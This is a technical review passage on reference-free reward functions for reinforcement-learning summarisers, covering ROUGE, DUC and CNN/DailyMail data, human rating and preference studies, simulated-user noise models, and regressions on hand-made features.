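# Reference-free summary rewards learned from human ratings

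## Summarisation, ROUGE and reinforcement learning

In automatic summarisation, a computer produces a short text that carries the main content of a longer one. Many summarisers of the late 2010s used reinforcement learning, in which the program writes a summary, a scoring function gives it a number called the reward, and the program adjusts itself to get higher rewards. In most of these systems, the reward measured how closely the output matched a reference summary, which a person had written for the same source. A reference-free reward needs only the source text and the candidate summary.

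Between 2018 and 2020 a group of researchers, most of them at or from the Ubiquitous Knowledge Processing (UKP) Lab in Darmstadt, learned reference-free rewards from human judgements. People rated summaries or chose the better of two, and the researchers fitted a function to the answers. In several of the best-known experiments, however, a program simulated the user's preferences using ROUGE, the standard score for comparing a summary with a reference. Such an experiment tests whether a method can recover ROUGE from a limited number of answers, not whether it can learn what readers like.

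### Kinds of summary, and two sources of data

An extractive summariser copies sentences or phrases from the source, while an abstractive one writes new sentences. Extraction avoids most grammatical problems and lowers the risk of false statements. Arumae and Liu (2019), in *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards*, preferred it because neural abstractive systems of the time sometimes altered facts. The two approaches overlap in practice. Arumae and Liu cite an estimate that about 35% of the sentences and 90% of the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in neural "abstractive" summaries appear in the source.

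Single-document summarisation takes one text as input, and multi-document summarisation takes a cluster of texts on the same topic. The second task is harder to learn. *Multi-document Summarization with Maximal Marginal Relevance-guided Reinforcement Learning* (2020) attributes this to a larger space of possible summaries, less training data, and repetition among the documents.

Two sources of data recur throughout this line of work. The first is a set of news clusters from the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), a series of summarisation evaluations. Each cluster comes with several human-written summaries, and the usual task is to summarise it in at most 100 words. Gao, Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Learning for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Extractive Document Summarisation*, give these sizes:

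| Dataset | Clusters | Documents | Average sentences per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUC 2001 | 30 | 308 | 378 |
| DUC 2002 | 59 | 567 | 271 |
| DUC 2004 | 50 | 500 | 265 |

The second source is CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles, each with a single reference summary. Systems are usually trained on about 287,000 of its article-reference pairs, and the test set has another 11,490 articles. In *Reinforced Extractive Summarization with Question-Focused Rewards*, Arumae and Liu (2018) counted an average of 29.8 sentences per article and 3.5 per reference in the CNN part.

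If a summary consists of four sentences, a 30-sentence article allows 27,405 different selections and an average DUC 2004 cluster allows about 200 million, ignoring sentence order. No person can rate more than a tiny fraction of these, and even a computer does better with an efficient search than by trying them all.

### How ROUGE works

ROUGE is a family of scores that count the word sequences a summary shares with one or more references. Chin-Yew Lin introduced it in 2004. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. In its recall form, the score for n-grams of length n is

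$$\text{ROUGE-}n = \frac{\text{number of } n\text{-grams shared by summary and reference}}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in the reference}}$$

where a repeated n-gram counts as shared no more often than it occurs in both texts. Precision divides the same count by the number of n-grams in the summary instead, and the F-score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. ROUGE-L replaces n-grams with the longest common subsequence: the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Work on DUC usually reports recall, since the length limit already stops a system from gaining by writing more. Work on CNN/DailyMail usually reports F-scores.

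Take an invented source sentence: "The city council closed the old bridge on Monday after engineers found cracks in two of its supports." Suppose the reference summary reads "The council closed the old bridge after engineers found cracks", and two systems produce these summaries:

- Paraphrase: "Officials shut the bridge because two supports were damaged."
- Near-copy: "The council closed the old bridge after engineers found no cracks."

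The paraphrase is a fair summary, but one added word makes the near-copy false. The reference has ten words and nine word pairs. The paraphrase shares two of those words ("the" and "bridge") and none of the pairs, while the near-copy shares all ten words and eight of the pairs.

| | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-2 recall | ROUGE-L recall | ROUGE-1 F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
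| Near-copy | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Using more references reduces the problem. If we add a second one, "Officials have shut a damaged bridge", and average ROUGE-1 recall over the two, the paraphrase's score rises to 0.43 and the near-copy's falls to 0.58. The near-copy still wrongly scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 0.80 to 0.15. DUC has several references per cluster, which helps somewhat, but CNN/DailyMail has only one per article. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) gives this as a further reason to distrust ROUGE as a reward on CNN/DailyMail.

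### Summarising as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning needs a task in which an agent moves from state to state by taking actions and collects rewards on the way. Ryang and Abekawa (2012), in *Framework of Automatic Text Summarization Using Reinforcement Learning*, cast extractive summarisation in this form, and describe their paper as the first to do so. Later work from Darmstadt kept the same design. Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2019), in *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation*, set it out as follows:

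- The state is the draft summary so far. At the start it is empty.
- An action either adds one sentence from the source to the draft or stops.
- The transition is trivial: the next state is the old draft plus the chosen sentence, or the end.
- The reward is zero for every action except stopping, when the agent receives a score for the whole summary.

A draft that runs over the length limit earns a penalty in place of a score. The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy, written π. If π(y) is the probability that the policy ends up with summary y, and R(y) is that summary's reward, then training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward:

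$$\mathcal{R}(\pi) = \sum_{y} \pi(y)\,R(y)$$

Ryang and Abekawa's program trained on each cluster for 300 rounds. It estimated how good each draft was likely to turn out, using a weighted sum of 104 features such as the draft's length and which of the cluster's 100 most important words it contained. It chose sentences at random, but favoured those that led to drafts with high estimates, and it corrected the weights once it had the final score. A "temperature" setting fell each round, so the program explored widely at first and later mostly repeated what had worked. After the last round, it built one summary by taking the action with the highest estimate at every step.

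Holding the reward back until the end slows learning, since a good score does not show which of the chosen sentences earned it. In *Fear the REAPER*, Rioux, Hasan and Chali (2014) tried scoring every partial summary instead, but ROUGE-1 on DUC 2004 fell from 0.398 with the delayed reward to 0.330 with the immediate one. Ryang and Abekawa stressed that the delayed reward also has a practical advantage, because a reinforcement learner only needs a score for the finished text, whereas exact optimisation methods such as integer linear programming need one that splits into separate contributions from sentences or pairs of sentences. The score can therefore be as complicated as its designer likes, and can even come from a neural network trained on human opinions.

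### Why ROUGE became the usual reward, and what it costs

Researchers already judged summarisation systems by ROUGE, so it made sense to train for it directly. Ordinary neural network training could not do this, because it relies on computing how the objective changes when the network's weights change slightly, and a count of matching words does not change smoothly. Reinforcement learning does not require a smooth objective. It also reduces a known weakness of supervised training, in which a model learns to continue human text but in use has to continue its own imperfect text.

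Computing a ROUGE reward requires a reference summary, so the system can train only on documents that somebody has already summarised. After training, the reward cannot be computed for new documents, because they have no reference. How much this second limit matters depends on which of two designs the summariser follows.

A cross-input policy learns from many documents and is then applied to new ones. Most reinforcement-learning summarisers of the period were of this type, and they could use ROUGE as the reward because their training documents had references. An input-specific policy, such as Ryang and Abekawa's, learns from scratch for each document or cluster it summarises. Its search space is much smaller, but because it learns at the moment of use, its reward has to work without a reference.

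Published comparisons of the two designs disagree. Böhm and colleagues write that input-specific systems perform far worse. But Gao and colleagues, in their reward-learning paper, tested one of each on DUC 2004 and found that the input-specific system scored higher. It was a re-implementation of the system by Rioux and colleagues and reached a ROUGE-1 of 37.2 (on a scale of 0 to 100), against 33.6 for a cross-input system with ROUGE as its reward. The cross-input system also needed 1,560 seconds of training per cluster on an ordinary workstation, then 4 seconds to summarise a new cluster. The input-specific system needed no prior training and took 31 seconds per new cluster. Gao and colleagues attribute the cross-input system's poor performance to the size of the DUC sets, which have far too few clusters for that kind of learning. Most likely, cross-input training works better where references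 are plentiful, as in CNN/DailyMail, and an input-specific policy is competitive where they are scarce, even with a crude reward. A better reference-free reward would help input-specific policies most.

### Agreement on systems and agreement on summaries

Researchers check a metric by comparing its scores with human scores, and they mostly report two statistics. Pearson's r measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, from −1 (perfectly opposed) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Spearman's rho applies the same calculation to ranks instead of scores, so it measures only how similarly the two sets order the items.

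Either statistic can be computed at the system level or the summary level. System-level correlation compares each summarisation system's average metric score over many documents with its average human score. Summary-level correlation compares the metric and human scores of individual summaries, such as five summaries of the same article. A metric can do well on the first and badly on the second. Suppose its score for any single summary has a random error of about 10 points. Averaging over 500 documents shrinks the error by a factor of about 22, to less than half a point, so the metric will rank systems correctly unless they are nearly equal. But it will be close to useless for telling apart two summaries of one article, because their individual scores still have the full error.

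Böhm and colleagues accept that ROUGE ranks whole systems reliably, but argue that it can hardly tell good summaries of a document from mediocre ones. That may be good enough for comparing two published systems, whose scores are averaged over many documents. A reinforcement learner, however, receives one score for one summary of one document and shifts its policy towards whatever scored higher.

A long training run over many documents would average out some of the random error, but not systematic errors such as ROUGE's bias towards copied wording, as in the bridge example. An input-specific policy is even less protected from errors in the metric, because it works on a single document and its search selects the highest-scoring summary, even if the metric has overrated it.

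### Rewards that need no reference at scoring time

The oldest reference-free rewards are formulas that a researcher wrote by hand. Ryang and Abekawa used

$$\text{score}(S) = \lambda \sum_{i} \text{Rel}(x_i) \;-\; (1-\lambda) \sum_{i<j} \text{Red}(x_i, x_j)$$

where the x's are the sentences in summary S. Rel, for relevance, adds a sentence's similarity to the source documents to a bonus for standing near the top of its document. Red, for redundancy, is the similarity between two chosen sentences. "Similarity" here compares weighted word counts. The constant λ was 0.9, so relevance dominated.

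Ryang and Abekawa also ran an integer linear program built to maximise their scoring formula, but its summaries were worse than those of their approximate search, with a ROUGE-1 of 0.347 against 0.390. Rioux and colleagues inferred that the score was at fault, since maximising it exactly produced worse summaries than maximising it approximately. They kept the formula but changed the similarity measure to a ROUGE-style count of n-grams shared with the source documents, with word pairs weighted four times as heavily as the other terms. ROUGE-1 rose to 0.403 with the same search algorithm, so the gain came from the reward.

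A second family of scores drops most of these hand-set rules and measures a statistical relation between summary and source, still without human labels. The standard example is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the word-frequency distributions of the summary and the source and measures how far each lies from that average. A low divergence means that the summary uses words in about the same proportions as the source. The distinction between this family and the hand-made formulas is not sharp, and the score by Rioux and colleagues falls roughly between the two. Other researchers trained scorers on large amounts of unlabelled text to judge whether sentences follow from each other, though they used these scorers to train cross-input policies.

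Gao and colleagues compared three such scores on DUC 2004 by their Spearman correlation with a ranking of summaries derived from ROUGE. Ryang and Abekawa's formula reached 0.145, the one by Rioux and colleagues 0.372, and the plain Jensen–Shannon divergence 0.570. These correlations measure how well each score predicts overlap with references, so readers might rank the three scores in a different order.

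Question-answering rewards, a more inventive alternative from the same years, still depended on references. Arumae and Liu took each sentence of the human-written summary and blanked out a name or a key word. For instance, they removed "Ebola" from "The first vials of an Ebola vaccine should land in Liberia Friday". A neural network then filled the blank using only the system's summary, and the reward rose with the probability the network gave to the right answer. Further terms in the reward controlled length and fluency, and one counted word pairs shared with the reference. The finished summariser needs neither questions nor reward when it runs, but training it requires references to make the questions. The benefit to readers was also uncertain. Böhm and colleagues report that people could answer the questions accurately from the 2019 version's summaries, but did not rate those summaries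 above the output of the best supervised system.

The remaining option is to learn the score from human judgements of summaries. Earlier researchers had fitted evaluation metrics to human scores, often with ROUGE itself among the inputs. A reward like the one Böhm and colleagues trained takes only the source and the candidate summary as input, so it can score any summary of any new document, and an input-specific policy can use it. People still have to supply the training signal, but judging machine-generated summaries is much less work than writing new ones.

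## Collecting human judgements of summaries

For CNN/DailyMail, the Darmstadt researchers reused ratings that another group had bought from crowd workers. For the DUC clusters, they asked 12 people which of two summaries was better, then wrote a program that imitates such answers, including the mistakes.

### Crowd ratings of 2,500 news summaries

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, collected the crowd ratings to make evaluation cheaper, not to train a reward. Automatic metrics cost nothing to run but are biased against some real improvements, while human judgements are unbiased but expensive. Their method asks people to rate a random sample of a system's outputs and runs an automatic metric on all of them. If the sample happens to contain outputs with unusually high metric scores, the method lowers its estimate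 of the system's quality to compensate:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - \alpha\, g_i\right)$$

Here y is a person's rating of an output, and g is the metric's score, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one over all outputs. The constant α is the covariance between the metric and the average human rating. Because g averages zero, subtracting it adds no bias and removes some of the random error from sampling.

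The number of ratings needed without the metric, divided by the number needed with it, is

$$\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\rho^2+\gamma}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the metric and people. The ratio γ is the variance among people rating the same summary, divided by the variance in quality between summaries. With the metrics of 2018, the method saved only 7–13% of the ratings. Chaganty and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method can guarantee a smaller error from the same metric and ratings, so larger savings need a better metric or more consistent raters. Rater noise alone sets a hard limit. At γ = 1, even a metric that agreed perfectly with people would only halve the number of ratings.

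The method saved little, but Böhm and colleagues reused the ratings to learn a reward. They report that the data cover 500 randomly chosen CNN/DailyMail articles, each with five summaries, the reference and one from each of four neural systems. Abigail See and colleagues built two of these systems, one of which could copy words from the article. Romain Paulus and colleagues built the other two, one with reinforcement learning and one without. Five crowd workers scored each summary for fluency, redundancy and overall quality on a three-point scale from −1 to 1. Böhm and colleagues used the average overall score as the target for their reward.

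The original paper describes the data slightly differently. It uses a scale from 1 to 3, the same scale shifted by two, but mentions only two or three raters per output. It also reports 10,000 judgements in total, including those of a separate set of answers to questions. Five overall ratings for each of 2,500 summaries would alone be 12,500, so the lower number of raters looks more likely, although this depends on what the researchers counted as one judgement.

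Böhm and colleagues misdescribe the data in their conclusion as "2,500 human ratings on 500 summaries". The data contain 2,500 summaries of 500 articles, with several ratings for each summary, so there were at least 5,000 ratings. The error matters because the same sentence contrasts the 2,500 ratings with the much larger training sets of supervised systems.

A more serious limitation is that Chaganty and colleagues studied language quality and left the choice of content for later work. One summary in their rating interface, about a thirsty monkey, ends "A bottle in the water bottle", which workers could mark down without reading the article. But a fluent summary that missed the main event could presumably get a high score, so "overall quality" in this dataset probably reflects mostly how well the summary is written.

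### How much the raters disagreed

Chaganty and colleagues measured the two variances behind γ for each question they asked about the summaries:

| Question | Variance between raters | Variance between summaries | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.32 | 0.26 | 1.23 |
| Redundancy | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Overall quality | 0.28 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Amount of editing needed | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

For overall quality, the two variances are equal, so half of the variation in single ratings comes from the summary and half from who rated it. Averaging over raters reduces the standard error of a summary's score to √(0.28/5) ≈ 0.24 with five raters and √(0.28/3) ≈ 0.31 with three, on a scale two points wide.

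This noise also limits how closely any reward can match the ratings. A reward equal to each summary's true quality would still correlate only about 0.91 with the average of five raters' scores, or 0.87 with the average of three. The limit is probably lower among summaries of a single article, because differences in quality between articles no longer contribute to the correlation.

The last row of the table comes from a different task, in which workers corrected the summary and the researchers measured how much they had changed. This cut γ to about a third of its value for overall quality, but raised the price from about $0.15 to $0.40 per summary. Requiring workers to edit the text also made their ratings more consistent and reduced spam.

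Workers gave noisier answers on a five-level scale than on a three-level one, and they could not reliably spot problems of focus or coherence in such short texts. The researchers also planted test items to catch inattentive workers, but ratings of these items were too subjective to justify rejecting anyone's work.

### Pyramid and responsiveness scores

The Text Analysis Conference (TAC), the successor to DUC, is an older source of human scores. Its 2008 and 2009 evaluations gave summaries a Pyramid score and a responsiveness score. For the Pyramid score, assessors list the facts in several reference summaries, weight each fact by how many of the references mention it, and check which facts the candidate summary contains. Responsiveness is a single rating of how well a summary meets the reader's stated need for information, taking readability into account.

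Both scores cover content, which the crowd ratings largely omit. But human scorers need references to apply the Pyramid method, so a function trained on Pyramid scores learns what the reference writers considered important, even if it is never given a reference. Böhm and colleagues list several earlier projects that fitted metrics to the TAC scores, including work by Maxime Peyrard and Iryna Gurevych at Darmstadt.

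### A study with 12 users

An interactive summariser has to learn from one person in a few minutes, so Gao and colleagues wanted to know how quickly and reliably people can compare summaries. For their 2019 study they recruited 12 native or fluent English speakers at their university. The summaries covered two DUC news topics. Because the events were years old, each participant first read two 200-word abstracts as background. The participants then did two tasks:

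- In ten pairs of summaries, they chose the one with more important information.
- In five other summaries, they marked every important pair of neighbouring words, as users of an earlier interactive summariser had to do.

| | Choosing between two summaries | Marking word pairs in one summary |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 43 seconds | 102 seconds |
| Usability rating (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 2.4 |

The standard errors were 3 and 4 seconds for the times and about 0.2 to 0.3 points for the ratings, so neither difference is likely to be due to chance. But a preference takes 43 seconds and yields only one yes-or-no answer, while participants marked 7.2 word pairs per summary, or one every 14 seconds. Which task is more efficient depends on how much a summariser can learn from each answer.

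In simulations, the earlier system collected up to 350 word pairs in ten rounds. At 14 seconds each, marking that many would take a real person about 82 minutes, while giving ten preferences would take about seven. The study gives good evidence that giving preferences is less tiring than marking word pairs, but it does not test whether it is easier than giving ratings, because nobody rated the quality of a summary.

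### Modelling users' errors

Gao and colleagues also expected people to make fewer mistakes when the two summaries differed more in quality. To test this they needed a number for the quality of each summary, which they called its utility. They computed it from the DUC references:

$$U^*(y) = \frac{10}{3}\left(\frac{R_1(y)}{0.47} + \frac{R_2(y)}{0.22} + \frac{R_{SU}(y)}{0.18}\right)$$

R₁ and R₂ are ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 recall. R_SU is ROUGE-SU4, which counts single words and pairs of words with at most four other words between them. The three divisors are roughly the best scores an extractive summary can reach on DUC data, so utility ranges from 0 to about 10.

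Four of the ten pairs had a preset utility gap of about 1, three had a gap of 3, two had a gap of 5 and one had a gap of 7. Reliability, the share of answers in which a participant chose the summary with the higher utility, rose with the gap. The results looked like a curve that starts at one half for a gap of zero and levels off towards one. Gao and colleagues therefore adopted a logistic model from earlier work by Viappiani and Boutilier.

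The model follows from a simple picture of how people choose. Suppose a person perceives the utility of each summary with a random error and picks the one that seems better. They choose y_i over y_j unless the errors are large enough to reverse the true gap. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) with scale m, then

$$P(y_i \succ y_j) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left[-\dfrac{U^*(y_i)-U^*(y_j)}{m}\right]}$$

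A larger m means noisier answers. For any m, the person is right half the time when the gap is zero, about 73% of the time when it equals m, and about 95% of the time when it equals 3m.

Gao and colleagues chose the m that made the participants' actual answers most probable. Let Δ be the utility gap in a question, and let c be 1 if the participant chose the higher-utility summary and 0 if not. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives the condition

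$$\sum_k \Delta_k\, c_k = \sum_k \frac{\Delta_k}{1+e^{-\Delta_k/m}}$$

where k runs over all the answers. In other words, the model must predict the right number of correct answers, with each question weighted by its gap. The solution was m = 2.14.

Gao and colleagues give two examples, both from a topic about Clarence Thomas's nomination to the US Supreme Court. In the first, the summaries have utilities of 5.02 and 3.99, so the gap is 1.03:

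$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.03/2.14}} = \frac{1}{1+0.618} = 0.618$$

Seven of the 12 participants (58%) chose the summary with the higher utility. In the second example the utilities are 6.52 and 1.46, a gap of 5.06:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-5.06/2.14}} = \frac{1}{1+0.094} = 0.914$$

All 12 participants chose the higher-utility summary. This is compatible with the model, since 12 independent people who each choose it with probability 0.914 would all do so about a third of the time. The question was also easy, because much of the losing summary was radio and television listings for the Senate hearings.

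The fit uses 120 answers, but these cover only ten pairs, and only three of the pairs have gaps above 3. Anything unusual about those three, such as the broadcast listings, affects the upper part of the curve. Gao and colleagues later ran an experiment with seven users, in which the share who preferred one set of summaries had a correlation of 0.953 with the model's predictions. This is very weak confirmation, because they calculated the correlation from only three document clusters and the p-value was 0.197.

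### When a disagreement is not an error

The model's main weakness is that its utility comes from ROUGE. If a participant preferred a good paraphrase to a near-copy of a reference, the answer counted as noise.

In the experiment with seven users, the summaries the system made for a cluster about John Lennon after ten rounds of interaction had an average utility 0.75 points lower than those it made without interaction. The model predicted that 42.6% of users would prefer the summaries made after interaction, but 57.1% did. Gao and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between ROUGE and the users' real judgements. With seven users, the difference amounts to about one person, so the result is a likely example of the mismatch but is too small to measure it.

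The fitted m therefore reflects both the user's slips and real differences between the user's taste and ROUGE. Random slips cancel out as the system asks more questions, but differences in taste persist, and a system that learned them would serve the user better. A simulation based on the model treats both as random mistakes.

### Simulated users

Researchers who want to compare many algorithms cannot ask real people every time. In the first version of their interactive system, Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2018), in *APRIL*, had already tested it with three kinds of simulated user:

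- The perfect user always chooses the summary with the higher utility.
- The constant-noise user chooses at random with probability c and otherwise answers correctly. Half of the random choices are right anyway, so the error rate is c/2. The paper used c = 0.1 and c = 0.3, which give errors in 5% and 15% of answers.
- The logistic-noise user follows the formula above. The paper used m = 0.3 and m = 1, because the 12-person study did not yet exist.

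The 2018 paper measured utility on a scale from 0 to about 3, since it used the same ROUGE formula without the factor of 10/3. Utility gaps on that scale are 0.3 times as large, so to compare the noise levels we multiply m by 0.3, which keeps the probabilities the same and gives 0.3 × 2.14 ≈ 0.64. The fitted user is noisier than one of the 2018 logistic users and more accurate than the other.

The next table gives each simulated user's chance of choosing the higher-utility summary, with gaps on the 0–10 scale.

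| Simulated user | Gap 1 | Gap 3 | Gap 5 | Gap 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Constant noise, c = 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Constant noise, c = 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Logistic, 2018, m = 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Logistic, fitted in 2019, m ≈ 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Logistic, 2018, m = 1 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

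The constant-noise users are far too accurate on close comparisons. When the gap is 1, even the noisier one is right 85% of the time, compared with 61% for the user fitted to real answers. An algorithm that asks about closely matched pairs will therefore look better with these users than it would with people.

Gao and two colleagues justified the ROUGE-based utility in 2018 by citing Zopf, who had found that human preferences between summaries correlate highly with ROUGE. A year later, all three co-authored the paper by Böhm and colleagues, which argues that ROUGE is a poor measure of the quality of individual summaries. The two positions are in tension, though not strictly contradictory, because DUC provides more references than CNN/DailyMail. Results obtained with these simulated users rely on the more optimistic position.

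### Ratings against preferences

The Darmstadt papers repeatedly state that people find it easier to compare two items than to score one, citing psychological research going back to Louis Thurstone in 1927. Gao and colleagues also point to the high rater variance that Chaganty and colleagues found. That argument is incomplete because Chaganty and colleagues did not collect preferences, and preferences might have been just as noisy.

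For the machine translation study *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler had 16 students rate 800 English translations of German sentences on a five-point scale. Another 14 students compared the same translations in 400 pairs and could also answer "no preference". The researchers repeated a quarter of the items to check each student's consistency. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

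| Agreement (α) | Five-point ratings | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Between people | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between people, after adjusting for each person's use of the scale | 0.28 | not possible |
| Same person, asked twice | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Between people, keeping only the most consistent raters | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Between people, leaving out the most disputed items | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Agreement between people was rather low, and about the same in both tasks. Individuals seemed more consistent with themselves when comparing, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also found comparing slightly easier, rating its ease 5.7 out of ten against 4.8 for the other task. The pairs should have suited comparison, since Kreutzer and colleagues had selected translations whose automatic quality scores differed widely.

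A later review, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), cites this experiment as evidence that ratings are more reliable, with 0.51 against 0.39. Those figures cover only the raters kept after filtering, eight of 16 in one task and five of 14 in the other. Before filtering, there was almost no difference. Gao and colleagues object that the translation study ignored how hard each question was. This is only partly fair, since Kreutzer and colleagues did examine disputed items and found that people struggled most with pairs of similar, equally flawed translations, which matches the effect of the utility gap.

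More recent studies of language-model output support comparisons more clearly, though with complications. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, asked 51 lawyers to judge legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers either compared two documents or scored each one against a detailed list of criteria. They preferred the document of higher intended quality in 66.9% of comparisons, but scored it higher in 54.2% of cases. Comparing was also faster, with a median of 1.9 minutes per judgement against 4.7 for scoring.

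However, the better documents were usually longer. When Yang and colleagues reversed the lengths in 300 comparisons, they estimated that about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. This is not necessarily bias, since a longer legal analysis may be better, but it could also mean that comparing was quick because people favoured the longer text. Since a list of criteria is much more work than one overall rating, the experiment also does not show whether comparisons beat the simple scale that Chaganty and colleagues used.

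*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, also found that annotators agreed more when comparing than when scoring, partly because they used the scale differently from one another. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores from 10% to 81%. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports better agreement for comparisons too, but its eight participants did not compare captions significantly faster than they rated them, probably because comparing required about twice as much reading.

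Reading time also means that not every preference will take 43 seconds. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people needed 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to a difficult question. Marking the passages they liked and disliked added only 36 seconds. For long texts, asking for only a single choice after so much reading may therefore waste annotators' time.

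The utility gap also affects consistency when it isn't measured with ROUGE. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between language-model replies and repeated their choices three days later. They preferred the same reply again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The participants judged the size of the difference themselves, so some of the inconsistency on close pairs must come from them rather than from a poor measure of utility.

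These studies support using preferences when one person has only a few minutes, but they do not show that preferences are always more reliable. Ratings have a practical advantage when many people contribute, because researchers can average them, correct for harsh and lenient raters, and convert them into preferences. Five rated summaries of one article provide up to ten preferences, one for each pair with unequal ratings.

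## Fitting a reward function to ratings and preferences

People can judge only a few of the possible summaries of a text, so a reward function has to extend their judgements to the rest. The earliest attempts used regression to weight hand-made features of each summary, such as how closely its vocabulary matched the source. Böhm and colleagues replaced the features with neural encodings of the article and the summary. They also compared training the function to reproduce the ratings with training it to reproduce only which of two summaries people rated higher.

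### Hand-made features

Louis and Nenkova (2013), in *Automatically Assessing Machine Summary Content Without a Gold Standard*, looked for ways to evaluate summarisers on texts that have no references. They assumed that a good summary resembles its source, and tested several measures of resemblance on the TAC data. These included cosine similarity, the share of the source's most typical words that appear in the summary, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the word distributions of the source and the summary, and A is the average of the two, the divergence is

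$$J(P,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[D(P\,\|\,A)+D(Q\,\|\,A)\right], \qquad D(P\,\|\,A)=\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{A(w)}$$

Suppose a source consists of two words in equal proportions and the summary uses only one of them. The average distribution is then 0.75 and 0.25, the two D terms are 0.21 and 0.42, and the divergence is 0.31. It would be 0 if the summary used both words equally, and 1 if it shared no words with the source.

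Louis and Nenkova also combined all their measures in a linear regression on the human scores. On the 58 systems of TAC 2008, the Jensen–Shannon divergence had a system-level correlation of 0.88 with Pyramid scores (ignoring the sign, since a low divergence is good) and the regression had 0.87, while ROUGE-1, which uses reference summaries, had 0.86. On the TAC 2009 data, however, the correlation fell to 0.74 for the divergence and 0.77 for the regression, compared with 0.92 for ROUGE-SU4.

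Within single clusters, the measures were much weaker. The regression correlated significantly with Pyramid scores in 37 of the 48 TAC 2008 clusters, while ROUGE-2 did so in all 48. With 58 summaries per cluster, a correlation of only about 0.26 was enough for significance. Louis and Nenkova concluded that their measures could not distinguish good summaries of a particular input from bad ones. Word counts identify important content only if the documents repeat it, and documents expressing differing opinions may repeat very little.

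Peyrard, Botschen and Gurevych (2017), in *Learning to Score System Summaries for Better Content Selection Evaluation*, aimed for agreement on individual summaries from the start. They fitted a support vector regression, which ignores small errors, to the TAC scores, using three groups of features:

- Comparisons with the references, such as ROUGE, a variant of ROUGE that also matches words of similar meaning, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between summary and references.
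- Comparisons with the source, such as the divergence from the source documents, n-gram coverage (the sum of the source frequencies of the summary's n-grams) and TF-IDF, which gives a high weight to words that are frequent in the source but rare elsewhere.
- Redundancy, which requires only the summary.

The next table gives some of their Spearman correlations with responsiveness, calculated within each cluster and then averaged.

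| Score | Needs references | TAC 2008 | TAC 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, single words | No | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Coverage, single words | No | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence from the source, single words | No | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ROUGE-2 | Yes | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Regression on all features | Yes | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Regression on the six best features | Yes | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Without references, the correlations were less than half as high. All six features in the best regression compare the summary with references, so the regression could not serve as a reference-free reward. Its lead over ROUGE-2 was also small, and may be partly due to Peyrard and colleagues picking the six features after testing them on the same data. However, the regression also beat ROUGE-2 on 150 new summaries of widely varying quality, with a Pearson correlation with human ratings of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for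 ROUGE-2.

### A learned score under optimisation

Peyrard and Gurevych (2018), in *Objective Function Learning to Match Human Judgements for Optimization-Based Summarization*, wanted a score that a summariser could maximise on new documents, so none of their features needs a reference. They used TF-IDF, coverage, redundancy and divergences from the source, and added the number of sentences and the overlap with the title. They measured redundancy as

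$$\text{Red}_n=\frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams in the summary}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams in the summary}}$$

Despite its name, this feature has its highest value, 1, when the summary repeats nothing.

One linear regression was fitted to the Pyramid scores and another to the responsiveness scores. Both matched human judgments more closely than any single feature or older scoring function in the comparison. For Pyramid scores, the average Spearman correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.49 for the best alternative.

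Peyrard and Gurevych then looked for the summaries that each function scored highest. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines a population of candidate summaries. Two annotators rated the output for ten topics from each year:

| What the system maximised | Human rating, TAC 2008 | Human rating, TAC 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Function learned from Pyramid scores | 3.65 | 3.77 |
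| Function learned from responsiveness | 3.78 | 3.88 |
| Function learned from ROUGE-2 | 3.89 | 3.82 |
| Weighted sum of all three | 4.09 | 4.03 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, no learning | 3.99 | 3.89 |

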